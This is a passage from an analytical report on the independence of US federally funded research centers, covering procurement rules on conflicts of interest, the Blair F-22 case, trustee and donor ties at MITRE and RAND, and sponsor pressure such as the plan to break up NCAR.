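These matters are now the basis of the decision, whereas under the old text a review "should" cover them. Even so, the third item requires the same agency to judge both how well a center serves it and how independent of it the center remains. A sponsor that is pleased with a center has little reason to examine the center's independence closely. The regulation does not require an outside reviewer, a published report, or a competition to choose the next operator, and it does not limit the number of renewals.

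When a sponsor no longer needs a center, it must tell the other agencies that use the center and let them take over. If none does, the center must be "phased out". The termination clause does not mention misconduct, so a sponsor that wanted to punish a center for breaking the rules would have to rely on the terms of its contract or wait for the next review.

### The unfinished rule on conflicts of interest

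The government has been trying to modernize its general rules on organizational conflicts since at least April 2011, when it proposed a revision that it withdrew ten years later. In December 2022 Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, which required new definitions, examples and standard contract clauses. The government responded with the proposed rule of January 2025, which included more than the definitions of the three kinds of conflict.

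According to the Federal Register notice, the proposal would require a bidder to disclose everything relevant to a possible conflict and explain how it planned to deal with it. A contractor that discovered a new conflict after winning the work would have to report it promptly, and might lose the contract. Any plan the agency and the contractor agreed on to reduce a conflict would become part of the contract. An agency could bar a contractor and its affiliates from certain future work, but only until a stated date or event. Small purchases and purchases of commercial products would be exempt.

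The proposal would require contracting officers to base a finding of conflict on hard facts rather than innuendo or supposition. It also states that experience from earlier government work does not by itself give a contractor an unfair advantage. Both provisions would protect contractors from poorly supported accusations. But suppliers can become cautious without hard facts, as aircraft companies did when they withheld information from Ramo-Wooldridge.

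The most useful part of the proposal for centers may be its treatment of affiliates. Its definitions cover the interests of "an entity or its affiliate", so a center could have a conflict because of its parent's business, even though the parent is free to compete for contracts. The parent exemption would then be separate from the center's duty to be free of conflicts. For example, a parent might lawfully win a contract to build a system and thereby make its center unfit to advise on that system.

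The proposal would leave open whether a center may use a firewall to deal with a conflict, as an ordinary contractor may. Under a strict reading of the duty to be free of conflicts, a center that needs a firewall has already breached that duty. Under a more practical reading, a conflict no longer counts once a firewall has removed its effect. The subpart on centers does not specify which reading applies, so in practice the sponsor has to decide.

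The 2025 overhaul did not settle any of this. The proposal would have moved the conflict rules from Part 9 of the regulation, on contractors' qualifications, to Part 3, on business ethics. The FAR Council left the proposal out of the rewritten Part 3 it released in September 2025 but promised to address it "in subsequent policy", according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Releases Revisions to Parts 3, 17, and 45*. The council has since begun formal rulemaking on both parts. It proposed a new Part 3 in June 2026, in a joint rule with Part 49 described in Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity Specific Process*, and a new Part 9 that September. As with Part 35, the proposals do not themselves change the regulation.

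### The Defense Department's additional rules

The Defense Department has additional requirements for the ten centers it sponsors. Under its Instruction 5000.77, which governs how defense agencies manage the centers, the sponsor approves each project before the center takes it on, so officials can first consider whether the work belongs at a center or with an ordinary contractor. Prior approval also lets the sponsor stop a study before it starts. For a center that wants to examine an awkward subject, this may matter more than anything in the five-year review.

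The department's centers also face a limit on how much work they can do. In its annual defense spending laws, Congress caps their total staff-years of technical effort, a measure of professional labor, and the department divides that total among the centers. The limit keeps sponsors from moving ever more work to organizations that do not have to bid for it, which was industry's complaint in the 1960s. It does not make the work less biased, and a center near its ceiling may have to turn away a useful project that a sponsor has the money for.

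The Department of Defense may not fund a center if one of the center's directors or trustees also sits on the board of a profit-making company under contract to the department, unless the department has approved a conflict-of-interest policy for the center's board. The rule dates from the appropriations act for fiscal 1992, and the department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* carries it into the new text. The rule does not mention trustees who own shares in a defense company or advise one for a fee, so the policy has to cover those ties.

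As an exception to the ban on competing, the same document lets three defense laboratories respond to solicitations for programs that promote research, development, demonstration or technology transfer. They are MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The exception comes from a statute, which shows that the ban is a policy choice. Congress can relax it when it would rather have a laboratory's ideas than protect the laboratory's competitors. The exception does not cover the department's study centers and engineering centers, including those that RAND and MITRE run.

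### Who enforces the rules

Subpart 35.4 relies on the sponsor to write the agreement, receive the disclosures, conduct the review and decide on renewal. It contains no fines and creates no inspector or tribunal. The specific penalties come from other sources, mainly general federal contract law and Congress's control of defense money.

| Requirement | Who checks | What can happen if a center or agency breaks it |
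|---|---|---|
| Objectivity and independence | The sponsor, at least once every five years | The agency head can decline to renew |
| Freedom from organizational conflicts | The sponsor and its contracting officers | The sponsor can withhold work, demand changes or decline to renew |
| Full disclosure to the sponsor | The sponsor | No specific penalty in the subpart |
| No competing for federal contracts | The sponsor, and the agency running the competition | The agency can reject the center's bid, and a losing company can protest |
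| Work within the center's mission | The sponsor, through prior approval at defense centers | The sponsor can refuse the project |
| No trustee on a defense contractor's board without an approved policy | The Defense Department | The department may not fund the center |
| Report to Congress before funding a new defense center | Congress | The agency may not spend defense money on the center |

The ban on competing is probably the easiest of these rules to enforce. Bids are visible, and companies that lose to a center have a reason to complain and can take their complaint to the Government Accountability Office. Conflicts of interest and lapses of objectivity are harder to detect. A supplier may suspect that a center has biased its advice, but it cannot see the center's disclosures to its sponsor, and the subpart gives it no right to demand an investigation.

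Closing a center is the sponsor's strongest penalty, but it would also hurt the sponsor. An agency may create a center only if nobody else can meet its need effectively, so closing one would leave the agency without help that it has formally declared it cannot get elsewhere. Under the regulation, sponsors are also supposed to keep their support reasonably steady, so a sharp budget cut would be an awkward punishment. Replacing the operator is a more credible threat. The organization that broke the rules loses the contract, while the center and its mission continue and many of the staff may stay. The White House's science policy center got a new operator in 2003, though a change of operator does not in itself imply that the old one did anything wrong.

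## Have the rules kept the centers independent of contractors?

The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Research* (2019), the latest broad review of conflicts of interest at defense centers, found that all five of the Defense Department's study and analysis centers had conflict policies that incorporated key elements of the department's rules. The finding is reassuring about the policies, but it doesn't show how often people break them or whether contractors' interests have ever altered a center's advice.

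### What GAO checked

GAO's auditors read the federal regulation, the department's Instruction 5000.77 and the centers' own policies, and interviewed department officials and representatives of the centers. They asked whether each center had identified any conflicts between fiscal 2013 and 2017, and how it dealt with them. Three organizations run the five centers: RAND, which applies one policy to its three defense centers; the Institute for Defense Analyses; and the CNA Corporation, which runs the Navy's Center for Naval Analyses.

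The gaps GAO found were small. Only the Institute for Defense Analyses explicitly required annual conflict-of-interest training in its written policy, though the others told GAO they provided it anyway. CNA locks employees out of its time card system if they skip the training, so they go unpaid until they finish it.

GAO also collected examples of the policies at work. A RAND employee who inherited stock during a project sold it, and another left a project because a spouse did commercial work in the same area. CNA moved an employee whose spouse worked for the Navy. These cases suggest that staff use the procedures, but the centers supplied the examples themselves, and GAO did not publish how many conflicts the centers had found. The centers' representatives also told GAO that they try to resolve potential conflicts before these become reportable. This is sensible, but it means that a sponsor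 may never learn how often problems come up.

The same review covered 22 research projects, which GAO chose to illustrate why the department used the centers and what it did with their work, but GAO did not test the projects for bias. Its finding is therefore about policies, with some evidence about practice but none about whether the research was biased. One way to test for bias would be to compare a center's past cost estimates with what the weapons eventually cost, and see whether the errors favored companies with ties to the center's staff or trustees.

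Centers outside the Defense Department may have weaker policies. In 2008, GAO found that some agencies had no specific requirements on personal conflicts of interest for the centers they sponsored.

### Dennis Blair and the F-22

The best-documented breach happened at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an operator with written policies. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral, became its president in November 2003. He was also a director of EDO Corporation, which made missile launchers for the Air Force's F-22 fighter, and of Tyco International, which made small electronic parts for it. While he held all three positions, the institute completed two studies of the F-22's costs.

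Congress had asked for the first study, which the institute delivered in August 2005. It was an independent estimate of the cost of buying the aircraft and finishing its development. The second, delivered in May 2006, compared buying 60 aircraft under a single three-year contract with buying them one year at a time. The law allows a multiyear contract only if it meets six conditions, one of which is substantial savings. The institute estimated savings of $225 million to $235 million, or about 2.5%, according to *Preying On The Taxpayer*, a July 2006 report by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The Air Force relied entirely on the second study to show Congress that the contract met the savings condition.

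POGO reported that Blair held 1,787 EDO shares and 30,000 stock options. It also reported that Lockheed Martin, the F-22's main contractor, had promoted the study to Senate offices before senators voted on the contract, when Blair's ties to EDO were not yet public. At a hearing that month, John Warner, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the situation "extremely, extremely disturbing" and told the Pentagon to clean it up, according to Government Executive's *Senator concerned contracting report may have been tainted* (2006).

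The *Washington Post* had reported Blair as saying in an interview that he had been heavily involved in the study of the three-year contract, and that the institute had no conflict-of-interest policy for its officers. He later testified that he had confused the two studies. The institute did have a policy, and its general counsel recalled that Blair had signed an acknowledgment of it when he joined.

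Warner and two other senators asked for an investigation. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General interviewed Blair and ten other witnesses, including six analysts who had worked on both studies. It also reviewed the institute's policies, Blair's disclosure forms and corporate filings. Its report, *Alleged Conflict of Interest* (2006), is dated November 30.

The inspector general concluded that Blair had violated the institute's standards by failing to withdraw from all F-22 work that could affect EDO or Tyco. The employee handbook required staff to stay out of any work related to a company in which they had a significant interest or position. It counted a directorship as such a position and generally barred regular employees from holding one. During the search for a president, Blair and the search committee had agreed that he would stay out of studies that concerned EDO.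 He alone decided that the 2005 estimate was not such a study, without consulting anyone at the institute. He reasoned that the work was rather mechanical, that EDO supplied only one subsystem, and that the president should ensure the quality of an important study for Congress. Yet he evidently understood the rule, because in December 2005 he withdrew from a study of equipment for jamming roadside bombs on the grounds that EDO and a Tyco subsidiary made the equipment.

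The institute had the information it needed to stop him. Blair listed both directorships on the disclosure forms he filed as a trustee every year from 2003 to 2006. Each year the general counsel summarized the trustees' forms and sent the summary to the board chairman and to Blair, as president. The inspector general found that the institute's oversight had been too weak to detect or correct his failure to withdraw.

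The inspector general concluded that the breach "had no impact" on either study. For the 2005 estimate, Blair spoke at a kickoff meeting and attended two review sessions, at which he gave no guidance, according to the analysts. For the 2006 study, he signed the task order, received progress reports every two weeks and read the final version. All six analysts testified that neither he nor anyone else had influenced the 2006 report, and that its savings figure was consistent with their working papers.

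This is good evidence that Blair did not interfere directly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stepping Down Anyway* reported that Richard Nelson, one of the institute's researchers, also pointed out that the study had found the Air Force's own savings estimate too high. One would not expect that from a study slanted toward the contractors. The F-22 accounted for less than 3% of EDO's sales, so the company had a limited stake in the study's findings. But the inspector general relied heavily on asking analysts whether the head of their organization had influenced them, and did not describe any attempt to recalculate the savings. An analyst who knew about Blair's directorships could have chosen an assumption slightly more favorable to the contractors without being asked. The investigation was not designed to detect that, though there is no sign that it happened.

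Blair left EDO's board at the end of July 2006, donated his shares to a charity and gave up his options. He resigned from the institute in September, which POGO's *No More Conflicts for Admiral Blair* called no surprise after months of criticism. The inspector general made no recommendations but noted that the institute was strengthening its ethics program. The finding returned to the news in January 2009, when Barack Obama chose Blair as director of national intelligence (The Washington Times, 2009).

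The institute's procedures looked considerably stronger by the time of GAO's 2019 review. An automated system checked staff for ties to industry, including those of household members, when they joined and at the start of each project. The institute could waive a financial interest in a single company only if it was worth less than $15,000. Blair's EDO shares would have been worth more than twice that at the company's share price in the summer of 2006, and he also had options and a seat on the board. The Defense Department had tightened its requirements too. In 2011 it told every parent organization to adopt policies on both organizational and personal conflicts, and its 2018 instruction explicitly covers chief executives and trustees. It is unclear how much of this was a response to Blair's case.

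The case also shows that a review of policies can establish little about a center's independence. In 2006 the institute's sponsoring agreement already required a "written, rigorous" conflict-of-interest system. The institute had one, and its general counsel said the department had approved it. A review like GAO's that spring would probably have found the policies in order. The ban on competing did not prevent the conflict either, because the institute had nothing to sell and the conflict came from its president's other job.

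### Trustees with industry careers

Few center executives are now known to hold a directorship like Blair's, but trustees often have ties to industry. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) reviewed how the Defense Department managed its centers, including whether it adequately protected their objectivity. GAO found that the trustees had a broad network of affiliations with private companies, universities and government, but it did not establish that these affiliations had influenced any of the centers' work.

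MITRE advises the Defense Department on what to buy, and one of its trustees also holds posts at defense companies. In September 2026 its board elected Jonathan Moneymaker, who ran Boeing's intelligence systems group and later built the defense technology company BlueHalo to about $1 billion in revenue before AeroVironment bought it for $4.1 billion. *Jonathan Moneymaker Joins MITRE Board of Trustees* (Jamison, 2026) reports that he chairs the US board of Kongsberg, a Norwegian maker of defense systems, and the board of LeoLabs, which tracks objects in space and works on missile defense. He is also a director of an optics and laser company and a maritime technology company, and advises the investment firm Blackstone.

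Jamison's article does not mention any recusal rules. MITRE must have an approved conflict policy if a trustee also sits on a defense contractor's board, but an outsider reading about the appointment cannot tell when Moneymaker would have to step aside.

In 2006, for example, the Institute for Defense Analyses required trustees to withdraw, without being asked, from any vote or discussion on an issue involving a company in which they were directors or had a financial interest. The inspector general found that Blair had complied with this policy but had broken the one for employees.

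A rule like this works better for a decision about one company than for broader questions. A decision to expand an operator's work on space surveillance, for example, could affect several of a trustee's companies without naming any of them. Trustees do not normally write or edit studies, so their influence is less direct than a president's. They also bring knowledge that a board needs. MITRE's chief executive said that Moneymaker's experience would help its work with the government on complex systems. A board without anyone from industry might have to rely more on former officials, who have ties to the sponsor instead.

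### Spin-offs, affiliates and a rejected merger

The ban on competing applies only to the center, not to the rest of its parent organization. In 1996 GAO found that the Defense Department had not historically exerted strong control over parents' work outside their centers. The department considered the risk of abuse low and generally let each sponsor design its own safeguards, which varied in rigor. Its written rules are now stricter. Instruction 5000.77 requires each sponsoring agreement to set out any limits on the parent needed to preserve the center's integrity, and to bar the center itself from commercial work. The exemption for parents is therefore narrower at defense centers than the general regulation suggests, though how much narrower depends on each agreement.

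In 1996 MITRE spun off some of its work into a new company, Mitretek. Barry Horowitz, Mitretek's chief executive, said that the company could diversify because it operated outside the constraints on defense centers, and that it needed more varied work to attract and keep good staff. Nextgov's *Mitre spinoff targets broader client base* (1996) reported that Mitretek would negotiate contracts directly with agencies, without competition, as MITRE had done, rather than bid against commercial companies. But Mitretek also planned a subsidiary to do similar work for private customers and help pay for the parent's operations.

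Expertise built up at MITRE could therefore have reached a commercial business in two steps. The plan was not necessarily improper, because Mitretek was a separate company and its promise not to compete went further than the regulation would have required of an ordinary contractor. The weakness, as with a parent organization, is that staff who have read suppliers' files can move to the separate company without a waiting period. The reports on Mitretek do not show that this happened.

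MITRE later set up another affiliate, MITRE Engenuity, a nonprofit foundation for working with private industry. Its projects included testing commercial security products. MITRE also runs a cybersecurity center for the government. A security company could therefore partner with one part of MITRE while another part advised an agency that might buy the company's products. This could be a conflict of interest, depending on who paid for the work and how well MITRE kept the two activities apart.

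The government has also refused to let a for-profit contractor merge with a center's operator. In 1996 Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) wanted to merge with the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation. SAIC and the Air Force worked out a plan to handle the conflict of interest, according to Washington Technology (1997). About 400 Aerospace experts would move into a separate unit that advised program managers, and SAIC would not bid on any program the unit supported. After about five years, other companies could compete for the unit's work.

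The government rejected the deal in November. The Air Force concluded that the change would damage Aerospace's role as a trusted agent, even with the separate unit. TRW had tried and failed to solve much the same problem with a separate board in 1958, and the government again decided that internal barriers were not enough. This is the clearest case of officials protecting a center's independence from a contractor when it meant giving up something, in this case a plan their own side had helped negotiate.

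### RAND's philanthropic money

The procurement rules cover donors much less than they cover contractors. RAND receives gifts for work outside its centers, and since 2023 some of the largest for AI have come from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in the AI developer Anthropic.

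The first of these gifts, $5.5 million in April 2023, paid for a technology policy training program and a research fund on emerging technology, according to the grant records of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023) lists another $10.5 million that October, which also supported RAND's graduate school and a new center for research on China. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, could spend both gifts at his discretion.

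On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that introduced reporting requirements for developers. That December, *Politico* reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). Critics connected this to Open Philanthropy's money and its links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many people in the movement worry about catastrophic risks from AI. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND exists to research critical topics of the day and share that research.

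The dispute soon reached Congress, where a House committee warned NIST about its plans for outside AI safety research, with RAND as a prospective partner. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported that the philanthropic grants had also drawn scrutiny within RAND. In a later letter to Matheny, the Senate Commerce Committee complained that the order contained all six policy recommendations that a senior RAND official had made in testimony to Congress. The committee also alleged that RAND had personal and financial connections to Anthropic and OpenAI, the large AI companies that it said would benefit from the order. It said that Matheny belonged to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and that Tasha McCauley, a part-time RAND scientist, had been on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has said that Matheny left the trust in December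 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work.

The match between the testimony and the order is decent evidence that RAND influenced policy, as it is meant to, but weak evidence that donors or developers influenced RAND. Several people outside RAND were making similar proposals. The order also makes developers report to the government, which is not an obvious favor to them, although the committee thought it would help large companies against smaller ones. To show bias, the critics would need evidence that the money changed RAND's advice or that RAND suppressed a finding a donor would dislike.

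But a donor can have an effect without changing anyone's mind. According to Good Ventures' records, Matheny's earlier work on technology and security, in government and at a think tank, had impressed Open Philanthropy. A donor who finds people with similar concerns and pays for more of their work can shift the balance of expert advice that reaches the government, even if every report is honest. Conflict-of-interest rules are not good at catching this, because they apply to people who have a reason to give biased advice.

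The gifts continued after the dispute. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2024) records $2.5 million in April 2024, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2025) records the same amount in May 2025, both smaller than the earlier gifts. Open Philanthropy also gave $6 million, some time after July 2024, for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which is not an FFRDC despite its name. Including the two earlier gifts, the total is $27 million.

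The May 2025 gift was about 0.5% of RAND's revenue that fiscal year. Even if the undated $6 million arrived in the same year, the two would total less than 2%. The money could still fund a large share of RAND's work on AI policy, and Matheny's discretion over it makes it harder for outsiders to trace what it paid for.

According to the stated purposes of the gifts, none of this money went to RAND's four centers, and a philanthropic foundation is not a contractor selling to the government. The dispute therefore does not show that a center broke the rules. But critics in Congress attacked RAND as a whole, without distinguishing its centers from its other work, so an operator's outside income can damage its reputation for neutrality even when no rule is broken.

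### Work that companies could do

Industry's main complaint, unchanged since the early 1960s, is that the centers take work companies could do. A 1995 study for the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Defense Department, found that companies did not trust how the department used its centers, partly because they could not see how it made its decisions. The department set up an independent task force in response.

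The task force heard from all the defense centers and their sponsors, auditors, a trade association and commercial consultants. It concluded unanimously that much of the centers' work was of high quality but did not have to be done by a center (Defense Science Board, 1997). The centers' mission statements covered subjects as broad as "resource management" and "technology assessment", which many companies also worked on. The task force recommended that the department limit these statements to special research with no alternative source, open everything else to competition, and close any center that became too small to sustain itself.

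The department rejected almost all of this. In a reply printed with the report, its under secretary for acquisition argued that the task force had misunderstood the centers' purpose, which was to provide long-term relationships and advice free of commercial interests as well as to do work that nobody else could do. Less than 3% of the department's spending on research, development and testing went to the engineering and study centers in question. The Air Force recommended that the department ignore the findings and disband the task force. These officials knew the centers' work well, but they were also the centers' customers, so their reply cannot have done much to gain companies' trust.

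In a 2012 white paper, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, the Professional Services Council, the trade association for government service companies, called for more competition. According to Gallo's summary, the paper argued that private firms had become as good as the centers at systems engineering, and that a 2009 law on weapons purchases had led to a sizable number of engineering companies without conflicts of interest. It accepted that the centers have laboratories and test facilities that companies lack. The association's members would gain from more competition, which is a reason to check its claims.

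In 2016 the Defense Business Board, a group of business leaders who advise the Pentagon, thought that companies could by then provide most of the technical services once available only from a center. But it also saw sound reasons to keep using the centers in many cases, including concerns about conflicts of interest, the centers' access to companies' confidential information, and their long experience. In 2015 Congress had directed the Pentagon to review whether its technical advisers, including the centers, were gaining unfair advantages from their position.

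Part of the complaint concerns "mission creep", the gradual spread of a center's work into new subjects or to new customers. The Department of Energy requires an in-depth review when a laboratory run by its Office of Science wants to do outside work worth more than 20% of its operating budget. But GAO found in 2013 that the department did not consistently follow its own requirements for outside work. The cap on staff-years at defense centers forces officials to set priorities. Officials told GAO in 2018 that demand was well above the cap, so some projects had to wait. But the cap does not apply to work for other agencies. The Defense Business Board recommended that independent experts examine each center's mission and quality every seven to ten years. This would also address the task force's concern that the centers' users were judging whether they still needed the centers.

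Mission creep can affect independence as well as competition, because each new customer or subject can bring new companies whose interests the center has to track. A conflict check that was adequate for a few aircraft makers may miss a software supplier.

The centers' best answer to industry is that a company will show its secrets to an adviser that cannot compete with it, but not to a rival. McKinsey and Perot Systems, two commercial firms, had told the task force that clients often gave them sensitive data over long relationships. But those clients had chosen their adviser, whereas a center sees the secrets of companies that did not choose it and that may lose a contract because of its advice.

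The proposed SAIC merger is some evidence for this view. According to the under secretary's reply, companies that had routinely shared confidential information with Aerospace opposed the deal. Their own designs were in Aerospace's files, so they had more at stake than the service companies that wanted to do its work. Companies that supply the data have reason to want an adviser that never competes, even if companies that sell advice would like a chance to replace it.

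This argument supports banning an adviser from selling the kind of product it evaluates, but it does not show that the adviser must be an FFRDC or be exempt from bidding for its own work. An engineering company that sold only advice could compete with other advisers and still have no interest in which aircraft the Air Force bought. But a manufacturer could buy the company, as Melpar bought the Air Force's analysts at Corvey in 1957, and would then have an interest in the files.

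## Have the centers stayed independent of the agencies that fund them?

Centers have kept their funding after telling their sponsors that a plan was flawed. They have had much less protection when senior officials disliked the subject of the research or wanted something unrelated to it. A sponsor can act on that dislike in several ways, most of which don't involve asking anyone to change a finding.

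### How a sponsor can influence a center

The Defense Department approves each project at its centers in advance, so it can block a study without having to suppress a draft. A researcher who proposes an awkward subject may be told only that the department has other priorities. The department controls some other research partners less closely. According to Gallo, it leaves oversight of its University Affiliated Research Centers, which have similar long-term ties to the military, to the service or office that sponsors each one.

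Officials also decide how to divide the staff-years that Congress allows, and in 2016 the Defense Business Board thought it was unclear how rigorously they did this. Because the limit already forces some projects to wait, officials can always cite it to postpone a study they don't want.

*RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Task Order for Defense Research & Analysis* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Pentagon gave RAND's National Defense Research Institute a $452.5 million task order for research, modeling and wargames. That is nearly as much as RAND's revenue from all sources in fiscal 2025, which was $469.7 million. If the order runs for five years, as a $417 million award to the same institute in 2021 could, it will bring in about $90 million a year, or almost a fifth of RAND's revenue. The contract behind the order could eventually reach $985.6 million. But the Pentagon committed no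 money when it made the award, and it decides how much to release and when.

A sponsor can influence who reads a finished study. The purchasing regulation leaves publication largely to the agency. For work that may produce sensitive but unclassified information, a standard Defense Department contract clause also requires the contracting officer's written approval before release, except for fundamental research and material that is already public. A sponsor can limit a study's influence just by delaying its release, because a study of whether to buy an aircraft loses most of its value once the government has bought it.

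Sponsors can also restrict what a center says about its own treatment. In a February 2026 letter, the National Science Foundation (NSF) told the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), a weather and climate laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, that it was taking away the center's supercomputing facility. In the same letter, NSF barred NCAR and its operator from commenting publicly on the restructuring without an NSF official's approval, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

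Sponsors often need their centers as much as the centers need them, which limits what is apparently a sponsor's most powerful tool, the decision at least every five years on whether to renew a center's agreement. Gallo reports that from 1993 until at least 2021, Congress's annual defense spending laws prohibited the Defense Department from establishing new centers. The department therefore could not simply have closed a center and set up a more compliant one. This probably made the existing defense centers more secure than their five-year agreements suggest.

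### RAND and the Air Force

The best-known case of a center contradicting its sponsor is RAND's study of where to base American bombers. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND how to choose sites for new overseas bases. It planned to move its bombers to such bases in wartime and attack the Soviet Union from there. The RAND team, led by Albert Wohlstetter, concluded that the choice of sites mattered less than whether bombers at the bases would survive a surprise attack, and that too many would not. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954) recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the foreign bases mainly for refueling. The Air Force accepted the main recommendation after a long series of briefings.

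RAND could do this partly because its contract covered intercontinental warfare in general, which left its researchers free to replace the Air Force's question with a better one. A center that needs approval for each project has less freedom to do that. The advice was also easier to accept because RAND told the Air Force that its bombers were in the wrong places without questioning whether it needed so many. And since the report was secret, no general had to concede the point in public.

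RAND's relationship with the Air Force became more difficult when RAND acquired a second powerful client. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961, hired several RAND analysts to help him scrutinize the military services' budgets, and his office commissioned studies from RAND. McNamara also refused to put the B-70, a supersonic bomber the Air Force badly wanted, into production. Air Force leaders thought that an organization they had founded and still largely paid for was helping their opponents in the budget fight, and they tried to restrict its work for other clients.

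The Air Force had reasons beyond silencing an adviser. RAND's staff knew its plans and weaknesses, and some of them now worked for the office that decided the Air Force's budget. The Air Force worried about who would use its files, much as aircraft makers had complained about Ramo-Wooldridge in the 1950s. An exclusive relationship would have better protected the Air Force's secrets, but it would have left RAND with no other clients if the Air Force disliked its advice. RAND kept its other clients and continued to work for the Air Force.

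A more recent disagreement concerned the F-35, a fighter that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps fly in slightly different versions. The Pentagon had expected a shared design to be cheaper than separate aircraft. In *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?* (2013), a study for the Air Force, Mark Lorell and colleagues at RAND concluded that earlier joint programs had not saved money, and thought the F-35 would probably cost more over its lifetime than three separate fighters would have. The Air Force had asked for the study and RAND published it, which is a good sign of independence. But by then the program was too far along for a study to stop it, so the Air Force risked less by allowing publication than it would have ten years earlier.

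### Two MITRE contracts

JASON is a group of independent scientists, most of them university professors, who have advised the government on technical and often secret questions since 1960. MITRE managed the group's contract with the Pentagon, though JASON is not itself a center. In March 2019 the Pentagon told MITRE it was ending the arrangement and gave it about a month to wind down. The Pentagon said this was because it needed only one more study from the group, and a different kind of contract would make more sense for a single study.

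Some people outside the department suspected that JASON's blunt reports had made it unwelcome. The group had a long record of skepticism about weapons projects, which could have given officials a motive, but that does not show that anyone acted on it. The official explanation is not very satisfying either, since an agency that wants fewer studies can usually order fewer. On the public evidence, this looks like a poorly explained decision about policy and money. Within weeks the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, arranged its own contract with MITRE, and JASON continued its work.

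The other contract paid for the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known software flaw a standard identifier. Without it, two companies might use different names for the same flaw, and their customers would not know whether they had one problem or two. MITRE runs the list through its homeland security center, with money from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the program's board that funding for the list would run out the next day. After an outcry among security specialists, CISA extended the contract for 11 months, to March 2026.

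Retaliation is an unlikely explanation, because the list is a catalog and MITRE had not used it to tell the government anything unwelcome. CISA later attributed the scare to contract administration and said it had not been short of money. Budget pressure may have played a part, since the administration was cutting contracts across the government that spring, but the quick extension suggests that nobody in charge had decided to end the program.

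The episode still frightened the people who depended on the list. Several board members announced a separate foundation to run it, because they thought something the whole world used should not depend on a single government sponsor. They worried that one agency could stop the work by mistake, but they did not complain about bias.

### The plan to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research

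NCAR's case is much more serious, and lawsuits have made an unusual amount of internal correspondence public. NSF created the center in 1960, and the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a nonprofit consortium that now includes 129 colleges and universities, has run it ever since. NCAR's scientists study hurricanes, wildfires, storms and the climate. In a March 2026 letter to NSF, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the breakup, pointed out that NSF had renewed UCAR's agreement less than three years earlier, through 2028.

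The plan came from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). A November 2025 memo for its director, Russell Vought, discussed turning parts of the center into independent bodies or moving them into other institutions. On December 16 Vought announced on social media that NSF would break up the center. Neither NCAR nor UCAR had known about the plan.

NSF invited public comments on January 23, 2026, due by March 13. But on February 12, it told NCAR that it had already decided to transfer the supercomputing facility in Cheyenne, Wyoming. Its preferred new operator was the University of Wyoming. When UCAR's leaders asked an NSF official in March for the reason, he replied, "Because NSF has said so." NSF received about 2,500 comments and later admitted that it had not yet properly considered them.

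UCAR sued, and on June 1 Judge R. Brooke Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado temporarily blocked the transfer. Jackson found that NSF had probably acted unlawfully, because it gave no reason for its decision and disregarded its own consultation. He saw no evidence that NSF had ever complained about how UCAR ran the facility. The injunction covers the supercomputing facility but not the rest of the breakup.

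UCAR brought all its claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that requires federal agencies to act reasonably and explain their decisions. The purchasing regulation's duty of independence binds the center, so it is little help against a hostile sponsor.

#### Budget, policy or retaliation

Saving money does not seem to have been the main aim. *Inside the White House Plans for NCAR* (Zhang, 2026) describes internal emails in which OMB officials planned to keep the supercomputer and other large equipment running under new operators. The administration also asked Congress for $100 million for a new NSF program on water and energy, and officials wanted several of NCAR's laboratories to support it.

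The same emails are strong evidence that officials had a policy aim, which was to keep the center's weather research and get rid of its climate research. They had trouble telling the two apart. One official listed an atmospheric chemistry program as worth keeping because it helped with weather and wildfire models. A colleague replied that OMB was taking action against it because it studied greenhouse gases, "which informs regulations on emissions that the administration does not support." Another email included the objection that the center's climate work supported the Paris climate agreement. Internal documents also mention UCAR's diversity programs, but the judge could not see how moving a supercomputer would address them.

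An elected government is entitled to spend less on climate research. Vought accused the center of "climate alarmism", which is at least a claim about the quality of its work. But in the emails Zhang quotes, the objection is to what other people might do with the results, and a center cannot meet that objection by doing better science. The emails contain no argument that the research was wrong or that another laboratory could do it better.

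There is also good circumstantial evidence of retaliation against Colorado rather than the scientists. President Trump had spent months pressing the state's governor, Jared Polis, to free Tina Peters, a former county clerk then in state prison for crimes connected with the 2020 election. On December 15 Trump called Polis "weak and pathetic". The same day, a Trump aide scheduled a call to "prioritize Colorado" in a review of federal grants, according to Inside Climate News' *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center*. Vought made his announcement the next day. That week the government also ended millions of dollars in transportation funding for Colorado and twice denied it disaster relief. A senior White House official suggested that Coloradans might do better with a governor who wanted to work with Trump.

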